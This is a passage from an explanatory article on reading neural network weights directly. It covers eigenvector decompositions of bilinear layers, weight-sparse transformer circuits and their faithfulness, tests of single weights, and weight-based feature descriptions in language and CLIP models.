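4. Lay out each eigenvector as an image and colour its values.

(The digit networks first mix the pixels in a linear step. The researchers compute the eigenvectors after that step and use its weights to turn them back into images.)

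A bilinear version of the two-pixel network needs only one hidden unit, with w and u both equal to (1, −1). Its output is (x₁ − x₂)², and

Q = [1, −1; −1, 1]

One eigenvector, v, is (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 2. The other has eigenvalue 0 and adds nothing. For the input (3, 1), vᵀx is 2/√2, and its square is 2, so the activation of v, and therefore the output, is 2 × 2 = 4. The picture of v shows one pixel as positive and the other as negative, and it is correct whichever pixel is brighter. The expanded weights of the ReLU version were zero for both pixels.

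Unlike the colours in a weight map, the two colours in these pictures are interchangeable, because reversing every sign in v leaves (vᵀx)² unchanged. An image that matches only the blue areas or only the red areas activates the eigenvector strongly, while matches with both cancel. Whether the pattern counts for or against the class depends on the sign of λ, which the picture doesn't show.

### Patterns in the digit networks

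Pearce and colleagues trained networks with a single bilinear layer on the MNIST digits. The top eigenvector for each class resembled the whole digit or one of its strokes. For the class "5", the first two positive eigenvectors matched the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two matched the bottom of the digit. A typical negative eigenvector matched an upward curve in the top right, where a 5 should have a horizontal stroke. In networks trained on pictures of clothing, the eigenvectors matched edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

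Only a few of the patterns have much effect on accuracy. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), kept only ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than 1% accuracy. The patterns are also similar across training runs. The top eigenvectors of networks of the same size had a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, where 1 means identical. Part of this stability comes from the algebra, because multiplying w by ten and dividing u by ten leaves Q unchanged, whereas such rescaling changes a ReLU unit's map.

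The pictures also showed overfitting. In networks trained without regularisation, the eigenvectors had large values on scattered pixels near the edge, where digits rarely reach. To test whether these values mattered, Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors to calculate a faint mask, without running the network, and applied it only to edge pixels that were active in fewer than 1% of images. The mask lowered accuracy and pushed the network towards a chosen wrong digit, and both effects were larger than with a shuffled copy of the same mask. Adding random noise to the training images removed most of the edge pattern. In the earlier paper, a network trained with noise and weight decay was as accurate as one trained without them, but its pictures were much cleaner. The legibility of the weights therefore depends on the training as well as on the bilinear layer.

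A picture of a single eigenvector can still mislead. In the earlier paper, the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for "1" were all 4s. The network presumably doesn't classify them as 1s because a negative eigenvector detects the horizontal bar of the 4 and cancels the effect. Another eigenvector for "1" combined two slants of the digit, one in each colour.

The best evidence that the pictures reflect what a network computes comes from a task with a hidden rule. Stephen Casper set a puzzle in which a network labels a digit image "true" if it closely resembles a particular image of a 1 or that image's negative. Earlier solvers needed several methods, the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and decomposed the difference between its "true" and "false" scores. One eigenvalue was large and the rest were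 close to zero. The matching eigenvector showed the hidden 1 in blue and its surroundings in red.

This is an impressive result, but the task suits the method unusually well. The square in λ(vᵀx)² gives a large value for both strong positive and strong negative matches, which is almost exactly the rule. The researchers also didn't solve the original puzzle, because their method doesn't work on that network's design.

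### Explaining a single digit

The eigenvectors are the same for every image, so they can't explain a single decision on their own. An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue adds little to the score of an image that barely matches it, just as the investment with the larger weight contributed less to the forecast.

In an appendix, Pearce and colleagues explain the network's output on two test images by computing the activations for each one. The first is a badly drawn 5. Its positive activations were about equal for the classes 5, 6 and 8, and the network classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors suppressed "5" the least. The second is a 2 that the network classified as a 7. Its top stroke was fairly horizontal and its long stroke fairly straight, so it matched the leading pattern for "7" better than the curved patterns for "2". The negative eigenvectors hardly mattered in this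 case. Pictures of the eigenvectors alone could not have shown that suppression decided the first case but not the second.

These explanations have an advantage over most attributions because, without biases, the activations add up exactly to the score and need no approximation. But they assign the score to patterns rather than to individual pixels. At (3, 1), the output of the two-pixel example is (3 − 1)² = 9 − 6 + 1. The 9 comes from the first pixel and the 1 from the second, but the −6 comes from both together. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline splits the −6 equally, which gives the pixels scores of 6 and −2. Occlusion gives them 3 and −5, and being able to read the weights doesn't settle which method to use.

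### Bilinear layers in larger networks

Adding layers makes the weights much harder to read. With two bilinear layers, each eigenvector of the second layer has its own set of eigenvectors in the first. If each table has 300 eigenvectors, a digit has 90,000 first-layer patterns, and a third layer would make 27 million. *Weight-based Decomposition* therefore focuses on the strongest branches of a two-layer network. For the class "6", sharp lines typical of a 6 raised the score, while vague 6-like shapes lowered it. The researchers suggest that this helps the network reject digits that merely resemble a 6. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) extends the approach to a three-layer network that classifies photographs of house numbers with about 85% accuracy. The single-layer method doesn't work directly on this network, but the first layers behave almost linearly, so recognisable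 digits can still be recovered.

Bilinear layers make a language model's predictions only slightly worse. On a small model that writes simple stories, Pearce and colleagues measured a loss (prediction error) of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for a standard design trained on the same data. With equal training time, the difference almost vanished. They also found a group of weights that handles negation. One feature in it turns on when a word such as "not" is combined with a negative sentiment, and it makes positive words more likely. Two eigenvectors predicted this feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66. However, they chose the example by hand, and the features came from a sparse autoencoder, which has to be trained on the model's activations. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) makes the autoencoder itself bilinear, so that each feature's shape can be worked out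 from the autoencoder's weights.

### Networks with few connections

Gao and colleagues keep the transformer design but remove most of its connections. After each training step, they keep the largest weights in every table and set the rest to zero, removing more as training goes on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is left. When each neuron has only a few connections, a concept is harder to spread across many neurons, so the network is more likely to store it in one place.

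The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues then chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit, a set of parts that can still do the task when every other part is fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, dense model with the same overall loss.

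The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, few enough to describe in full. One early neuron responds to any quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark. Disabling these parts made the model much worse at the task.

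Gao and colleagues used a second circuit to predict how the model would handle new inputs. The model determines whether to close one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average, so the model would close only one bracket at the end of a nested list. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than the size of a circuit, because the researchers had not selected the circuit to pass this test.

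Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match leading models. Their circuits also usually can't be read from the weights alone. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections in total, so a patient reader might trace it without examples. The main channels of the bracket circuit have 283, and parts that the researchers left out of their description add another 1,217. The researchers think this circuit would be difficult to trace without data from the task.

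Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but the search for circuits could find ones that misrepresented the model. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned the task. In another circuit, one part responded to women's names, although the same part responded to men's names in the full model.

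The search has the same weakness as training an attribution method to score well on a deletion test. It accepts any combination of parts that gives the right output, even if the missing parts' effects just happen to cancel. Drori attributes the problem to the search, not to sparse training. Drori also set missing parts to zero instead of their average, which may have made the problem worse.

### Testing one weight at a time

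A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, drop the tasks and look for a short rule that says when a single weight matters. Their program works as follows:

1. Set the weight to zero and record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change.
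2. Show the most affected passages to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate rules as short programs. A rule might be "the current word is *import* or *from*".
3. Restore the weight only where the rule holds, and measure how much of the damage this repairs.
4. Restore it only where the rule does not hold, and measure again.

The share of the damage repaired is

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀) / (L_removed − L₀)

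where L₀ is the model's normal loss, L_removed is its loss without the weight, and L_rule is its loss with the weight restored where the rule holds. A weight counts as interpretable if some rule repairs at least 75% of the damage, its opposite repairs at most 25%, and the rule holds at no more than half of the positions in the text. The last condition excludes rules that succeed by covering nearly everything. A rule that held at a random half of the positions would repair only about 50%.

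In their strictest test, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried each rule on ten more samples of text that the language model had not seen. They counted a weight as robustly interpretable only if its average score was reliably high. The table gives the percentage of sampled non-zero weights that passed.

| Model | Same text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
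| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, mixed text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31%, which doesn't match these figures.)

The two middle rows are the fairest comparison, because Drori trained both models with the same design on the same stories. Sparsity raised the robust share from 1.5% to 9.6%. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed. The percentages varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

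Even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights failed. Some may have failed only because the rules were too simple, since they mostly describe one word or its immediate neighbours and can't easily express an idea such as "this passage is about a person". One weight in the quotation-mark circuit scored −0.98 when rules could include only the current token and 0.83 when they could also include tokens up to eight positions back.

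Passing the test is also a modest achievement. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. The test also resembles occlusion, applied to a weight instead of a pixel. The rules come from running the model on text with and without the weight, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have found them from the weight's sign and size.

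### New units for existing models

Most people who want an explanation already have a network and can't choose its design. Two recent methods read the weights of existing networks after changing the units. Both describe the new units in words rather than colouring raw weights over pixels.

WeightLens, from Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, works on language models for which someone has trained transcoders. A transcoder imitates one layer of the model using a large number of features, few of which are active at once. The contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is

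(activation of the earlier feature) × (fixed connection between them)

so the part that depends on the input separates cleanly from the part that depends on the weights. WeightLens uses the fixed part. It lists the tokens whose connections to a feature are unusually strong, and adds the tokens that describe any earlier features with unusually strong connections to it. Then it runs the model on each token by itself and keeps only those that activate the feature.

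The last step is essential. One feature in the model Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "all", but its strongest direct connections are to "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. These connections are examples of the interference that the Transformer Circuits Thread describes. WeightLens identified "all" through the feature's strong connection to an earlier feature that also responds to it.

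Golimblevskaia and colleagues used a language model as a judge to compare WeightLens's descriptions with ones based on the texts that activate each feature most. The judge could write new activating texts at least as well from WeightLens's descriptions as from the others. WeightLens did worse at covering everything that activates a feature, because many features depend on context. It produced checked descriptions for only 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. All the methods scored low when the researchers changed a feature and checked whether the model's output changed as described.

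In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) study CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. They take the weights that determine what information each attention head passes on and split them into 64 directions using singular value decomposition, a standard technique. Because text shares the space, they can describe each direction as a mixture of phrases without using any images. The mixture for one direction includes "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds".

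The program chooses phrases that reproduce the direction closely and are similar to one another, balancing the two goals. Another language model rated the lists as coherent, but the program had selected them partly for coherence, so the rating is better evidence that the descriptions are plausible than that they are faithful. Other checks are more informative. Replacing the last layer's directions with their phrase mixtures hardly changed CLIP's accuracy, and the photographs that best matched a direction usually fitted its description.

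In the most convincing check, Gentile and colleagues used photographs of birds against misleading backgrounds and removed the directions whose phrases described backgrounds. Accuracy on the hardest group of photographs rose from 47.9% to 70.6%, while removing the same number of directions at random lowered it to 45.1%. Other edits achieved less. For example, suppressing directions linked to nudity and violence raised the rate at which an unsafe image led to its safe caption only from 38.9% to 40.4%.

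The descriptions also leave out the attention weights, which determine where in the image a head takes its information from. A head may have a direction for "red", but the photograph determines whether the head uses that direction and which part of the image the red comes from.
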